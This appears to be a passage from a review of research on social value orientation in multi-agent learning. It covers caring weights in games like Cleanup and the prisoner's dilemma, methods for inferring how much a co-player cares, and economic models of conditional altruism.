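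A high total return can hide agents that earn little, so the researchers also compared median returns. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. The researchers take a higher median as a sign that agents have learned more general policies, since an agent that only cleans earns nothing itself. But they tested agents only with members of their own population, so the medians do not show how they would do with agents from other populations.

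### Variety or a better average

The mixed populations' advantage may come partly from their average orientation. Of the 80 mixed populations, 32 had a mean of 60° or 75°, where returns were highest, and no uniform population had a target between 45° and 90°. At 45°, the only mean that appears in both sets, the mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch and the uniform ones 666, but the standard deviation among the mixed populations was 236. In Cleanup, both earned almost nothing.

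McKee and colleagues tested more directly whether variety itself helps, using a regression within the mixed populations. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets was associated with a slightly higher median return when the mean target was high (p = 0.03). The same interaction was not significant in Cleanup (p = 0.30), so the evidence for a benefit is modest.

The successful mixed populations contained no selfish agents. In a population with a mean of 75° and the widest spread, a 0° agent would be more than six standard deviations from the mean. Populations with a mean of 15°, which did include nearly selfish agents, performed about as badly as the selfish populations. None of these experiments placed a selfish agent in a caring group.

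Even among agents that all cared a great deal about others' rewards, those that cared more earned less relative to the others. McKee and colleagues followed one population in each game for 100 episodes, with target angles that had a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets left more last apples uneaten and kept further from the others, which protected the patches. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and went to the river while more apples were still in view. For each extra degree of target, the angle between the others' average reward and the agent's own was 1.51° higher in HarvestPatch and 2.08° higher in Cleanup. A higher angle means that the others earned more relative to the agent, so the less caring agents gained from the work of the more caring ones. Testing whether this was exploitation would have required replacing a caring agent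 with a selfish copy and comparing what each earned.

### Caring agents as training partners

A group with varied orientations can also be used to train another agent. Madhushani and colleagues first trained four agents with linear orientations of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, which correspond to caring weights of about −0.27, 0, 1.73 and 3.73. The agents played spatial versions of the stag hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, in which players move around collecting green (cooperative) and red (defecting) tokens. When two players meet, each plays a mixed strategy set by its proportions of green and red tokens. Half of the training episodes paired an agent with a copy of itself and half with another member of the population.

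In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish learners in this mixed population could exploit the caring ones. The 60° and 75° agents have weights above 2/3, so they always do better by cooperating, while the other two always do better by defecting. If each agent always made its preferred move, a caring agent would meet one cooperator and two defectors and average 1 per encounter, while a selfish agent in its place would average 2.33. The two defectors would average 3.67 each, largely because they earn 5 against a caring agent but only 1 against each other. The real figures would be less extreme, because players start each round holding one token of each colour. Madhushani and colleagues reported which tokens the agents collected, but not what each agent earned.

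The researchers then froze the four agents and trained a new agent, the best-response agent, to maximise only its own reward when playing with them. For comparison, they trained another best-response agent against partners that had all learned selfishly. They also trained versions that played earlier checkpoints of the partners, a method called fictitious co-play. They then froze the new agents and tested them with partners that were not in their training. In the three two-player games, these test partners included unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat players, and players that permanently stopped cooperating after one or two defections.

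The fourth game, Externality mushrooms, has five players. A red mushroom rewards only the player who eats it, a green one rewards everyone, and a blue one rewards everyone except the eater. Eating an orange one is spiteful, since it slightly penalizes the eater and may destroy red mushrooms. Agents with five different orientations, from −15° to 90°, ate visibly different mixes of mushrooms, and those with the lowest angles ate red and even orange ones.

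In each test, the best agent scored 1 and the worst 0, and the table averages these scores over the tests for each game. The last column shows the scores of agents trained directly on the test partners, which serve as an approximate upper limit.

| Game | Varied partners | Selfish partners | Varied, with checkpoints | Selfish, with checkpoints | Selfish agent, no best-response training | Trained on the test |
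|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Externality mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

Selfish training partners produced the best agent in three of the four games. Varied partners produced the best agent only in the stag hunt, by 0.02, which is weak evidence given three training runs per condition and no margins of error on the scores.

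In the stag hunt, the selfish partners all learned to forage, so an agent trained with them learned to forage with everyone. The varied partners included hunters and foragers, and the agent trained with them tended to hunt with the hunters and forage with the foragers. Madhushani and colleagues say that it lost nothing by occasionally trying to hunt with foragers, but under their payoffs an agent earns 0 for hunting alone and 2 for foraging.

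In Chicken, the agent trained with varied partners also learned to respond to its partner, giving way to defectors and defecting on cooperators, but it scored lower overall than the agents trained with selfish partners. Those agents cooperated more and earned more against test partners that cooperated about 40% of the time, and most of the test partners leaned towards defection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the varied partners either always cooperated or always defected, and the best reply to both is to defect. So the agent trained with them learned to defect against everyone, which is a poor policy when six of the ten test partners respond to what it does. But the agents trained with selfish partners also defected against everyone and scored higher, and Madhushani and colleagues could not explain why.

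Training with partners of different fixed weights therefore led a selfish agent to adapt its behaviour in two of the games. The tests included defectors as outsiders, but only against these selfish agents, not the caring ones.

### People playing with agents of fixed orientation

In 2022, McKee and colleagues had people play with agents in Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins of both colours. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Leaving such a coin therefore gives up 1 to save the other player 2, which makes the choice a donation game with a threshold weight of 1/2. An agent at 45° is above that threshold, so it should leave the other player's coins alone even if that player keeps taking the agent's.

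The researchers trained selfish (0°) and prosocial (45°) agents against copies of themselves. The selfish agents took every coin, and their combined return stayed near zero. The prosocial agents learned to avoid the other player's coins and earned much more together. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its actions with random ones, giving four agents in all.

In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each agent, and received $0.10 per point. Their average bonus was $7.43, or about 74 points. In the second study, the researchers raised every payoff by 2 so that nobody could lose points, and 99 people earned an average bonus of $6.77 at $0.02 per point. These averages pool all four agents, so they do not show how much more a person earned with a prosocial partner. In the first study, each extra point a person scored with one agent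 rather than another multiplied the odds of preferring that agent by 1.12.

People preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones, and the clumsy selfish agent to the competent selfish one. They rated the prosocial agents much warmer (2.52 against 0.75 on a five-point scale in the first study) but slightly less competent (2.10 against 2.42). Ratings of warmth and competence predicted preferences better than people's scores did. Warmth raised an agent's appeal, while competence slightly lowered it.

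In the third study, instead of stating a preference, each of 301 people played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. A one-point increase in warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent by 2.10, while competence made no significant difference. A fixed prosocial weight therefore makes partners who can leave more likely to stay, a benefit that the agent's score would not measure.

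Some participants exploited the prosocial agents. One wrote, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy", and others said they felt bad about taking points from agents that were too nice. McKee and colleagues contrast this with work by Karpus and colleagues, who argued that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI. Guilt may limit how far people go, but these comments come from a post-game questionnaire and do not measure how much the agents lost. This study still comes closest to testing caring agents with selfish outsiders, because the participants had no part in the agents' training and could take whatever they liked.

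### Caring without seeing others' rewards

In most of these designs, an agent receives its co-players' rewards as numbers during training, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this access. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies that model to what it sees another agent experience to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. This estimate replaces the other agent's true reward in a standard fixed preference, such as a weight on the others' average outcome or a penalty for unequal outcomes.

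The agent can use the estimate to add a social term to its reward, or to decide how strongly to reinforce each of its actions. Mohamed and colleagues found that penalties for inequality worked only when added to the reward. They worked best when the agent also estimated how well the other agent was likely to do in future, because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples will soon grow for it. In two of the three games, a simple weight on others' outcomes worked better when used to decide how strongly to reinforce actions.

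In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must each lose 1 by pulling a lever before anyone at the door can collect 10. The highest possible total is 17, when three pull and two leave. Agents without a social preference never learned to pull the lever, while the best agents using estimated rewards reached 17. In Clean Up, they produced about as much as agents with access to true rewards. In Commons Harvest, a shared-orchard game like HarvestPatch, they did better than selfish learners but produced less than agents with access to true rewards.

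Mohamed and colleagues also measured how the agents divided the work and rewards. The most productive Clean Up agents had a positive weight on the others' true rewards and collected a total of 1,530 apples, but the poorest of the five earned nothing. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. With estimated rewards and a penalty for inequality, the total was about 12% lower, and each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples. In Escape Room, the same agents took the loss from pulling the lever every time unless each agent kept a running record of estimated earnings across episodes and discounted its own gains when it was ahead. Sharing the loss this way lowered the total by about a quarter.

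The method requires agents to see each other's observations and actions during training, and its estimates are accurate only if everyone is rewarded for the same events in the same way. When each agent saw only a small window of the map, the design whose agents had shared the work evenly earned nothing in Clean Up unless the agents had memory. The reward estimates remained accurate, but the predictions of future outcomes were faulty. In the main experiments, every member of a group used the same design, so no group included a selfish outsider.

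### Unequal agents and uneven splits

A preference for equal rewards can go wrong when agents do not start out equal. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give an example with two prisoners, the second of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If both cooperate, the first serves one year and the second six. If the first cooperates and the second defects, the first serves three years and the second five.

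If the second prisoner also loses α points for each year by which it is worse off than the first, mutual cooperation gives it −6 − 5α and defecting on a cooperator gives it −5 − 2α. The preference for equality therefore raises the advantage of defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α, because defecting narrows a gap that neither prisoner's behavior caused.

Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each agent's rewards to its own range, from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation then gives both players 0.67, and defecting on a cooperator gives 1 to the defector and 0 to the other. With these rewards, a penalty for being ahead discourages defection, and prevents it if the penalty is more than a third of a point for each point of advantage. The researchers also strengthen the social term for agents with more influence over the environment, to hold those agents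 to a higher standard, and replace global information with local feedback.

A linear weight does not have this problem. Adding five years to all of one prisoner's sentences lowers the value of every option by the same amount, so it does not change which option is best. A linear weight is still sensitive to scale, so an agent whose rewards are ten times larger counts ten times as much. Demir and colleagues report that cooperation emerges faster with their method than with existing ones when agents are unequal, but this does not show how the group's members would do against a selfish outsider.

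Wei and colleagues combine altruism with fairness in a single formula. Their paper carries a 2022 conference header but appeared online in July 2026. For two agents, the utility is

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is the share of weight that the agent keeps for itself and ρ controls how much it dislikes uneven splits. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum, which ignores how evenly the rewards fall. With α = 1/2 and ρ = 1/2, six points for one player and none for the other are worth 1.5, while three each are worth 3.

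With this formula, a strong enough dislike of uneven splits can produce conditional cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without any change in the agent's parameters, as a target angle with a strong enough penalty can. With α = 1/2 and ρ = 1, the agent cooperates with everyone. Cooperating with a defector gives the agent 0 and the partner 5, and the agent values that outcome less as ρ falls. When ρ is below about 0.43, it prefers mutual defection, which gives each player 1, so it defects on defectors. It still cooperates with cooperators because it prefers 3 each to 5 for itself and 0 for its partner.

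That calculation is for a single round. Wei and colleagues instead apply the formula to the rewards each agent collects over the rest of an episode, so an agent that cleans the river can get credit for apples that others eat later. In Cleanup and Harvest, their agents earned more in total and shared the rewards more evenly than standard learners and agents with a simple aversion to inequality. These comparisons between groups do not show whether the agents would stop cooperating with a selfish outsider, as the single-round calculation predicts for a low ρ.

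## Estimating how much a co-player cares

To match its weight to a co-player's, an agent has to estimate the co-player's weight. It can't observe that weight directly, so it has to work out which weights would have made each of the co-player's choices worthwhile.

### Bracketing a weight

A player in the donation game gives only when its weight w exceeds c/b, so each choice shows whether w is above or below that ratio, but not by how much. Suppose for now that the co-player never makes mistakes, knows both amounts and expects nothing in return. An observer can then narrow the range by changing the ratio from one choice to the next. In this sequence, the cost of giving stays at 1 and only the benefit changes.

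| Choice | Benefit b | c/b | Co-player | Range left for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | gives | above 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.80 | refuses | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.63 | refuses | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.56 | gives | 0.56 to 0.63 |

Repeating a choice with the same ratio of c to b adds no information about w. With b = 3 and c = 1, a hundred gifts still show only that w is above 1/3. The prisoner's dilemma used in earlier sections is almost as coarse, because it has only two thresholds, 1/4 and 2/3.

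Refusals also don't give a lower bound on the weight, since a selfish player and a spiteful one both refuse at every ratio. In Albarracin and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, pairs that put a weight of 0.6 on their own payoff and −0.4 on the partner's defected together on 100.0% of rounds, and purely selfish pairs did so on 99.9%. To tell them apart, an observer has to let a player give up some of its own payoff to harm its partner. A player who gives up 1 to make a partner lose 3 must have a weight below −1/3, if it gets nothing else in return.

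### When the co-player makes mistakes

Real players slip, and a slip at the first choice above would send the rest of the search into the wrong range. Under the softmax rule introduced earlier, which allows for such mistakes, the probability of giving is

P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w × b − c)))

where β is the player's precision. Take β = 4, b = 2 and c = 1. A player with w = 0.7 gives 83% of the time and one with w = 0.3 gives 17% of the time. One gift therefore makes the higher weight about five times as likely relative to the lower one, and one refusal cancels it. After two gifts and a refusal, the odds are back to five to one.

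Weights close to the threshold take much longer to separate. At w = 0.55 the player gives 60% of the time, and at w = 0.45 it gives 40% of the time. An observer would need about 38 choices, on average, to reach odds of twenty to one. Larger stakes are a quicker route. With b = 20 and c = 10 the ratio is the same, but a wrong choice now costs the player ten times as much, and a single gift gives odds of about 55 to one. (This assumes that the player's precision per point of reward stays the same when the stakes rise.)

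The observer usually doesn't know β either. A player who gives 60% of the time at b = 2 and c = 1 could have w = 0.55 and β = 4, or w = 0.75 and β = 0.8. The observer can tell them apart at a second ratio, since at b = 1.25 the first player gives 22% of the time and the second 49%. So even in a simple game with no strategy and no history, the observer needs many choices at several ratios.

### Tracking four traits at once

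The particle filter in Albarracin and colleagues' agents deals with repeated play, where a co-player may also be responding to what the agent did. Each particle is one complete guess about the co-player, made up of four numbers: a general bias towards cooperating (α), a sensitivity to how the agent last behaved (ρ), a precision (β) and a caring weight (λ). Under a given guess, the co-player cooperates with a probability equal to the logistic function of

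β × (α + ρf + 5λ − p − 1)

Here f is 1 if the agent cooperated in the previous round and −1 if it defected, and p is the probability the co-player assigns to the agent cooperating. The last three terms are the advantage of cooperating for a player with weight λ, as worked out earlier for this game.

After each round, the filter multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that particle assigned to the co-player's actual move, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The prediction for the next round is the weighted average over all particles. The more closely the particles agree, the more the agent relies on this prediction rather than on a simpler forecast from the history of play. The agent's bonus for informative moves applies only to λ.

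For example, suppose p is one half and two particles both have β = 4. One cares about the agent, with λ = 0.6 and α = ρ = 0. The other is selfish but reciprocates, with λ = 0 and ρ = 3. If the agent has just cooperated, both give a 99.8% chance of cooperation, so the co-player's cooperation leaves their relative weights unchanged. If the agent has just defected, the caring particle still gives a high chance of cooperation and the reciprocating one a chance near zero, so the co-player's next move almost settles which is right. An agent that always cooperates therefore learns only about the sum α + ρ + 5λ and can't tell how much of it is care.

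A problem that is harder to fix is that bias and care enter the formula only as α + 5λ, so a co-player with λ = 0.6 and no bias behaves exactly like a selfish one with a bias of 3. With these payoffs, the agent can't tell the two apart, whatever it does and however long it plays. How it divides the sum between bias and care depends on the particles it started with. Different payoffs would help. If every payoff doubled, the caring player's advantage from cooperating would double too, while the bias would stay at 3. With p at one half, the caring player would then cooperate almost always and the biased one half the time.

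The published runs look consistent with this. Against a partner with λ = 0.7, the filter's estimate of α rose to a strongly positive value, although the partner chose its moves from weighted payoffs with no bias term. The filter seems to have attributed some of the partner's care to α. Albarracin and colleagues don't report how close the estimated λ came to the true value. The near-perfect Brier score mentioned earlier measures how well the filter forecasts moves, and it can forecast them very well even when its particles imply different reasons for them.

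### Separating taste from care

The filter requires known payoffs, but outside a laboratory game an observer often doesn't know what the other player wants for itself. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) try to infer both this and how much the player cares about others. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain recorded behaviour. They assume that each agent maximises its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism level times the average intrinsic reward of the others. This level, which they write as λ, is the plain caring weight w and can be negative.

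Suppose a cook keeps passing onions to a colleague. She may care about the colleague's dishes, or she may like passing onions. If we only see her with this colleague, we can explain the same behaviour by assuming more altruism and less of a taste for passing. If she also works with someone who has no use for onions, we can tell the two explanations apart, because she would keep passing them only if she liked doing it.

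Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. If each agent appears in at least two groups, and the groups behave differently enough to satisfy a condition on how the environment changes under each, an observer can recover the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. The observer must know the agents' exact policies, and those policies must form a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent follows a softmax rule given how the others play.

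With limited recordings, they estimate instead, in four steps:

1. For each group, they infer a range of plausible policies from the recorded moves and draw samples from it.
2. They propose intrinsic rewards and an altruism level for every agent.
3. They score the proposal by how far the sampled policies are from each agent's softmax response under those rewards. A smaller gap gives a higher score.
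4. They combine the scores across groups, average over possible levels of precision, and repeat with new proposals to build up a distribution over rewards and altruism levels.

The tests used random games with three players drawn from a pool of four, which gives four possible groups. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, and the true altruism levels lay between −5 and 5. The table gives the error in the estimated altruism level, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

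| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method above | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method, assuming equilibrium play | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL, an earlier method | not tested | 3.313 |

The direct method did well even with one group, but it had an advantage because the researchers generated the recordings from the kind of equilibrium play it assumes. It was much less reliable in four-player games.

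An error of 0.024 is larger than it looks because it is a squared error on a wide scale. If "random guessing" means a uniform draw between −5 and 5, it corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 in w. Estimates this accurate would distinguish a devoted partner from a hostile one, but they would often not show whether a co-player's w is above or below the thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma.

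The second test was a small kitchen based on the game Overcooked, where three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. The error was 0.008 with all three pairings and 0.076 with only one. The researchers then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that used the estimated rewards and could be set to any altruism level. With the two-step estimates, raising the partner's altruism level helped the remaining chef almost as much as it did with the true rewards. With MAMQL's estimates, raising it did not help the chef and sometimes left the chef worse off, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of the chef's rewards.

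The method assumes that players know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each is equally altruistic towards everyone. The second assumption is a serious limitation here because it makes every observed player a fixed-weight player. The method learns from differences in how an agent behaves across groups, so if the cook cares about one colleague and not another, it can't attribute the difference in her behaviour to how much she cares about each, and will most likely get her tastes wrong instead. Villin and Dimitrakakis list altruism that depends on past actions as future work.

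### Reading orientation from the way people drive

Robotics researchers had already tried to estimate orientation during an interaction. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) wanted a self-driving car to predict whether a human driver would let it in. They first learned what drivers generally value, such as comfort and progress, from recordings of traffic on a Los Angeles highway. In their model, an SVO angle φ sets how much weight each driver gives to its own reward and to the other driver's, in the linear form given earlier.

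To estimate φ, the program predicts the path the driver would follow under each of a set of candidate angles, given that the other cars are also choosing their best paths. The closer a predicted path is to the driver's actual path, the higher the probability the program assigns to that angle. It updates the estimate as new positions arrive, and the car uses the estimate to plan its own move.

On 92 recorded merges, the researchers compared the squared error in predicted positions with that of a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles. With the baseline error set to 1.0, a model with purely selfish drivers had an error of 0.947. Choosing the best constant angle for each merge reduced the error to 0.821, and letting the angle change during the merge reduced it to 0.753. Most of the improvement over the selfish model therefore came from letting drivers care about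 each other, and a smaller part came from updating the estimate.

The estimates were informative only while the cars were affecting each other. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was vague at first, moved quickly to the true value as the two cars negotiated, and drifted away afterwards. As with a donation question, the estimate depends on the driver having a chance to give something up, which a driver alone on the road doesn't have.

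The angle may reflect a driver's current manoeuvre more than their orientation. In one recorded merge, the estimate for the second driver went from egoistic to prosocial and back within several seconds as the car dropped back to open a gap and then closed it. People's scores on the slider measure, by contrast, stay fairly stable over a week. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, but a driver whose lane is about to end has less room to be generous.

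*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) takes the same approach. It keeps a probability distribution over each nearby driver's angle and updates it as the driver moves. A diffusion model, which generates paths by gradually removing noise, uses this distribution and three seconds of driving to predict the next five seconds. On the same highway data, extended with a second road, the average position error of the best of several predicted paths was 0.28 m, against 0.35 m for the best competing method. On German highway data it was 0.24 m against 0.31 m. The drivers' true angles are unknown, so these errors can't show whether the angle estimates are right.

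One of Zhou and colleagues' examples gives reason for doubt. A car moving at about 7 m/s, in a lane that another driver wants to enter, gets an estimate that climbs towards 135°, which they interpret as strong altruism. But 90° already means caring only about the other driver, and at 135° the cosine that multiplies the driver's own reward is negative. A driver stuck in slow traffic would leave the same gap.

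One difficulty is that driving rewards don't divide neatly between people. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) argues that avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so a researcher has no obvious way to label it as one driver's reward or the other's. A driver who brakes could be protecting themselves or the other driver.

Accurate prediction doesn't solve this. For example, *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses no caring weights, fitted ten traits to each of 819 vehicles and reproduced their paths with a mean error of 1.00 m. The recordings still did not determine how strongly drivers avoid conflicts or how much they mind steering hard, because those two weights barely affected how well the model matched the data. In tighter situations than the recorded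 ones, 43% of simulated conflicts ended in a collision until the researchers set both weights from safety and comfort targets and stiffened the model's barrier against contact.

### Selfish players who expect repayment

The bracketing rule at the start of this section assumed that the co-player expects nothing in return. If it expects a gift now to bring it an extra G later, it gives when w × b + G exceeds c, so a gift shows only that

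w > (c − G) / b

With b = 3 and c = 1, a gift with no prospect of return implies that w is above 1/3. If the co-player expects a return of 2, the same gift implies only that w is above −1/3, so the co-player could be selfish or even mildly spiteful.

In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat player, with both sides aware that there are ten, a selfish player who plans ahead cooperates nine times and defects in the last round, for a total of 32. Defecting one round earlier as well would reduce the total to 30. A player with a weight w above 2/3 cooperates all ten times. The two behave identically until the final round, when the tit-for-tat player can no longer retaliate. A defection in that round shows only that w is below 2/3, since a player with w = 1/2 would also defect.

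An observer who ignores a co-player's planning will overestimate how much it cares. Albarracin and colleagues' agent that looked two rounds ahead almost always cooperated with tit-for-tat, although its λ was only 0.3. An observer who assumed that the agent looked only one round ahead and expected tit-for-tat to cooperate would need a λ of about 0.54 to explain this. The corresponding w would be about 1.2 instead of 0.43.

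### Caring players who have been wronged

Suppose an observer and a co-player both give in rounds 1 and 2 of a donation game. The observer refuses in round 3, perhaps by mistake, and the co-player refuses in rounds 4, 5 and 6. Anyone who saw only the last three rounds would think the co-player was selfish. With the full record, the observer can see that the co-player began refusing only after the observer did, which suggests reciprocity.

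The observer can test whether a co-player is retaliating by giving for two more rounds without waiting for a reply. A co-player who was retaliating may start to give again, while one who has no interest in the observer or its future gifts will not. A selfish player who wants repayment would also start again, so the observer still needs to see the co-player make a choice that the observer can't repay. Players who never forgive will look selfish to this observer however long it waits, and only how they treat others would show that they care about anyone.

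The observer also has to decide whether to estimate the weight a co-player gives its reward now or the weight the co-player would give it if relations improved. A wronged player may give the observer's reward no weight now but plenty after a reconciliation. An estimate from recent moves captures the current weight, which is enough to predict the next round but misleading about whether cooperation can be restored.

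### Strange tastes that look like spite

Suppose a co-player can walk home by a short path or a long one. Taking the long path means extra effort, which lowers its own reward by 1, and trampling the observer's plants, which lowers the observer's reward by 3. It takes the long path five days in a row. If effort is all it cares about for itself, its weight on the observer's reward must be below −1/3, which is spite. But if it also enjoys the view from the long path by an amount worth 2, it would make the same choice with any weight below 1/3, including zero.

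Watching the same walk for more days can't show whether a player takes the long path for the view or to trample the plants beside it, but moving the plants can. A player who likes the view stays on the long path, while a spiteful one takes the short path to save effort. If the plants are now beside the short path, the spiteful player has another reason to take it. Villin and Dimitrakakis use groups for the same reason. Changing who is affected, while keeping everything else the same, separates what a player wants for itself from what it wants for others.

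### Feigned care

An agent has a further reason to give when it knows someone is judging it. Suppose an observer sets ten donation choices, in each of which the player can give up 1 so that the recipient gains 2, and promises help worth 30 to anyone who gives every time. A selfish player gives up 10, receives 30 and passes with the same ten gifts as a player whose w is 0.8. Over the whole test c is 10, b is 20 and G is 30, so passing shows only that w is above −1, which means that even a player that dislikes the recipient's gain could pass.

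A co-player has no reason to pretend when it believes nobody will see its choice, or when the help has already arrived and can't be taken back, so these choices are more informative. The second kind, though, exposes a pretender only after it has received the help. The observer could also use a test that requires the co-player to give up more than the help is worth to it. If the co-player had to give up 40 in total to provide a benefit of 80, a selfish player would refuse and a player with a weight of 0.8 would still give. But any player with a weight above 1/8 would also give, and the observer can calculate that threshold only if it knows what the help is worth to the co-player. A co-player that suspects every choice is a test will keep giving as long as it has something to gain by it.

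Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge in their introduction that the same behaviour can come from a desire to help, harm or manipulate. Their model and those of Albarracin and colleagues and Schwarting and colleagues all omit any reward an agent gets from what an observer concludes about it, so a convincing pretender's gifts would count as evidence of care in all three.

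## Rules that set an agent's weight from its estimate of the co-player

An agent that has estimated how much a co-player cares about others still needs a rule for turning that estimate into the weight it gives the co-player's welfare. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules, which can give opposite results for the same co-player. For example, someone who helps everyone unconditionally gets the most care under one rule and almost none under another.

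### Mixing one's own altruism with the co-player's

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, wanted a single model of why people give money away in some economics experiments and pay to hurt each other in others. Each player in his model has an altruism coefficient a, a number between −1 and 1 that never changes and that only the player knows. Player i's weight on player j's payoff is

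w_ij = (a_i + k × a_j) / (1 + k)

where k, which Levine writes as λ, lies between 0 and 1. If k is 0, the player ignores the co-player's character and has a fixed weight. If k is 1, the co-player's altruism counts as much as the player's own. Player i can't see a_j, so it uses the value it expects given what j has done so far. Players know that their moves reveal their character in this way, and they allow for it when they choose.

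Levine estimated the numbers from the ultimatum game, in which one player demands part of $10 and the other accepts the remainder or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing. He used data from the last of ten rounds of an experiment that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries.

| Demand | Share of demands | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 28% | 100% |
| About $6 | 52% | 82% |
| About $7 or more | 20% | 65% |

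A selfish second player would have accepted all of these. Levine assumed that altruistic players demand $5, normal players $6 and spiteful players $7, so the first column of percentages also gives the share of each type in the population.

A fixed weight can't account for these figures. More players rejected the $7 demand than there are spiteful players, so some normal players must have rejected it while others accepted, which means normal players were indifferent. Accepting gives the second player $3 and the proposer $7, so a player is indifferent when 3 + 7w = 0, or w = −3/7. If normal players had that weight towards everyone, they would have valued making a $7 demand at $3.71 and a $6 demand at $3.43, so they would have demanded $7. With k above 0, a normal player can put a lower weight on a proposer whose $7 demand looks spiteful than on a stranger.

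Levine found that k has to lie between 0.22 and 0.58. He settled on 0.45, with a coefficient of −0.9 for spiteful players, −0.22 for normal ones and 0.29 for altruistic ones. The rule then gives these weights:

| Player | Towards a spiteful co-player | Towards a normal one | Towards an altruistic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful (20%) | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 |
| Normal (52%) | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
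| Altruistic (28%) | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Every type treats a more altruistic co-player better. In a donation game with c/b = 0.2, altruistic players give only to each other.

The 0.29 figure comes from McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede game. Two players take turns either taking a pot of money or passing it on, and the pot doubles with each pass. At the last move, the second player can take $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the first player gets $6.40. Eighteen percent passed. Levine reasoned that altruistic players must have been indifferent between taking and passing, which makes their weight 2/7, or about 0.29. He then applied the full set of numbers to the earlier moves without adjusting anything and calculated how much players lost by not making the best choice. The average loss per player per game was about 1.5 cents if his model is right, and 14.5 cents if all players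 were selfish.

The same values roughly fit how many people contributed to a common pool in a third experiment. However, the model predicts that people contribute everything or nothing, and most contributors gave only part of what they had. The model also predicts that nobody gives money to a passive recipient, because every coefficient is below 1, but people do.

The model also predicts too much spite. With Levine's numbers, a normal player would pay up to about 22 cents to make a randomly chosen stranger lose a dollar, and a spiteful one up to about 69 cents. In a public goods experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, players could harm each other at a cost to themselves but seldom did. Levine took this as evidence that people retaliate against bad treatment itself, as well as the bad character it reveals.

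### Trust that depends on the game

In *The Life Game*, Cheng, Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) built a more conditional rule for agents that face a different game every round. In each round, two players simultaneously choose between two actions in a symmetric game whose payoffs are drawn at random from 0 to 9. The actions have no labels, so agents cannot play tit-for-tat.

Their agent first checks whether the players would earn the most together by both choosing the same action. If so, it treats that action as cooperating and classifies the game by how much trust cooperating takes. In a type 1 game, such as the stag hunt, both players earn more by cooperating than either could when their choices differ. In a type 3 game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the largest total, but one player can earn more by not cooperating, at the other's expense. Types 2 and 4 extend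 types 1 and 3 to games with ties.

The agent has a trust level for each co-player, from 0 to 4, and cooperates only when the level is at least as high as the type of the game. The level starts at 4. If the co-player defects in a game of type i, the level drops to i − 1, unless it is already lower. A defection in a prisoner's dilemma lowers the level to 2, so the agent stops cooperating with that co-player in prisoner's dilemmas but still hunts stag with it. A defection in a stag hunt lowers the level to 0. Cheng and colleagues designed the levels to prevent a chain of retaliation between two players who both want to hunt stag but disagree about the prisoner's dilemma.

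When trust is high enough, the agent acts as if the co-player's payoff mattered as much as its own (w = 1). Otherwise it cares only about its own payoff (w = 0) and tries to predict the co-player. It has five models of uncooperative players, counts how often each has been right, and picks its best reply to the most accurate model's prediction. If none has been right at least 70% of the time, it assumes the co-player chooses at random.

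The agent forgives once the co-player has cooperated f times in games of a given type, restoring its trust to the level associated with that type. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent with f = 1 behaves like tit-for-tat, while an agent that doesn't forgive never cooperates again after the co-player defects once.

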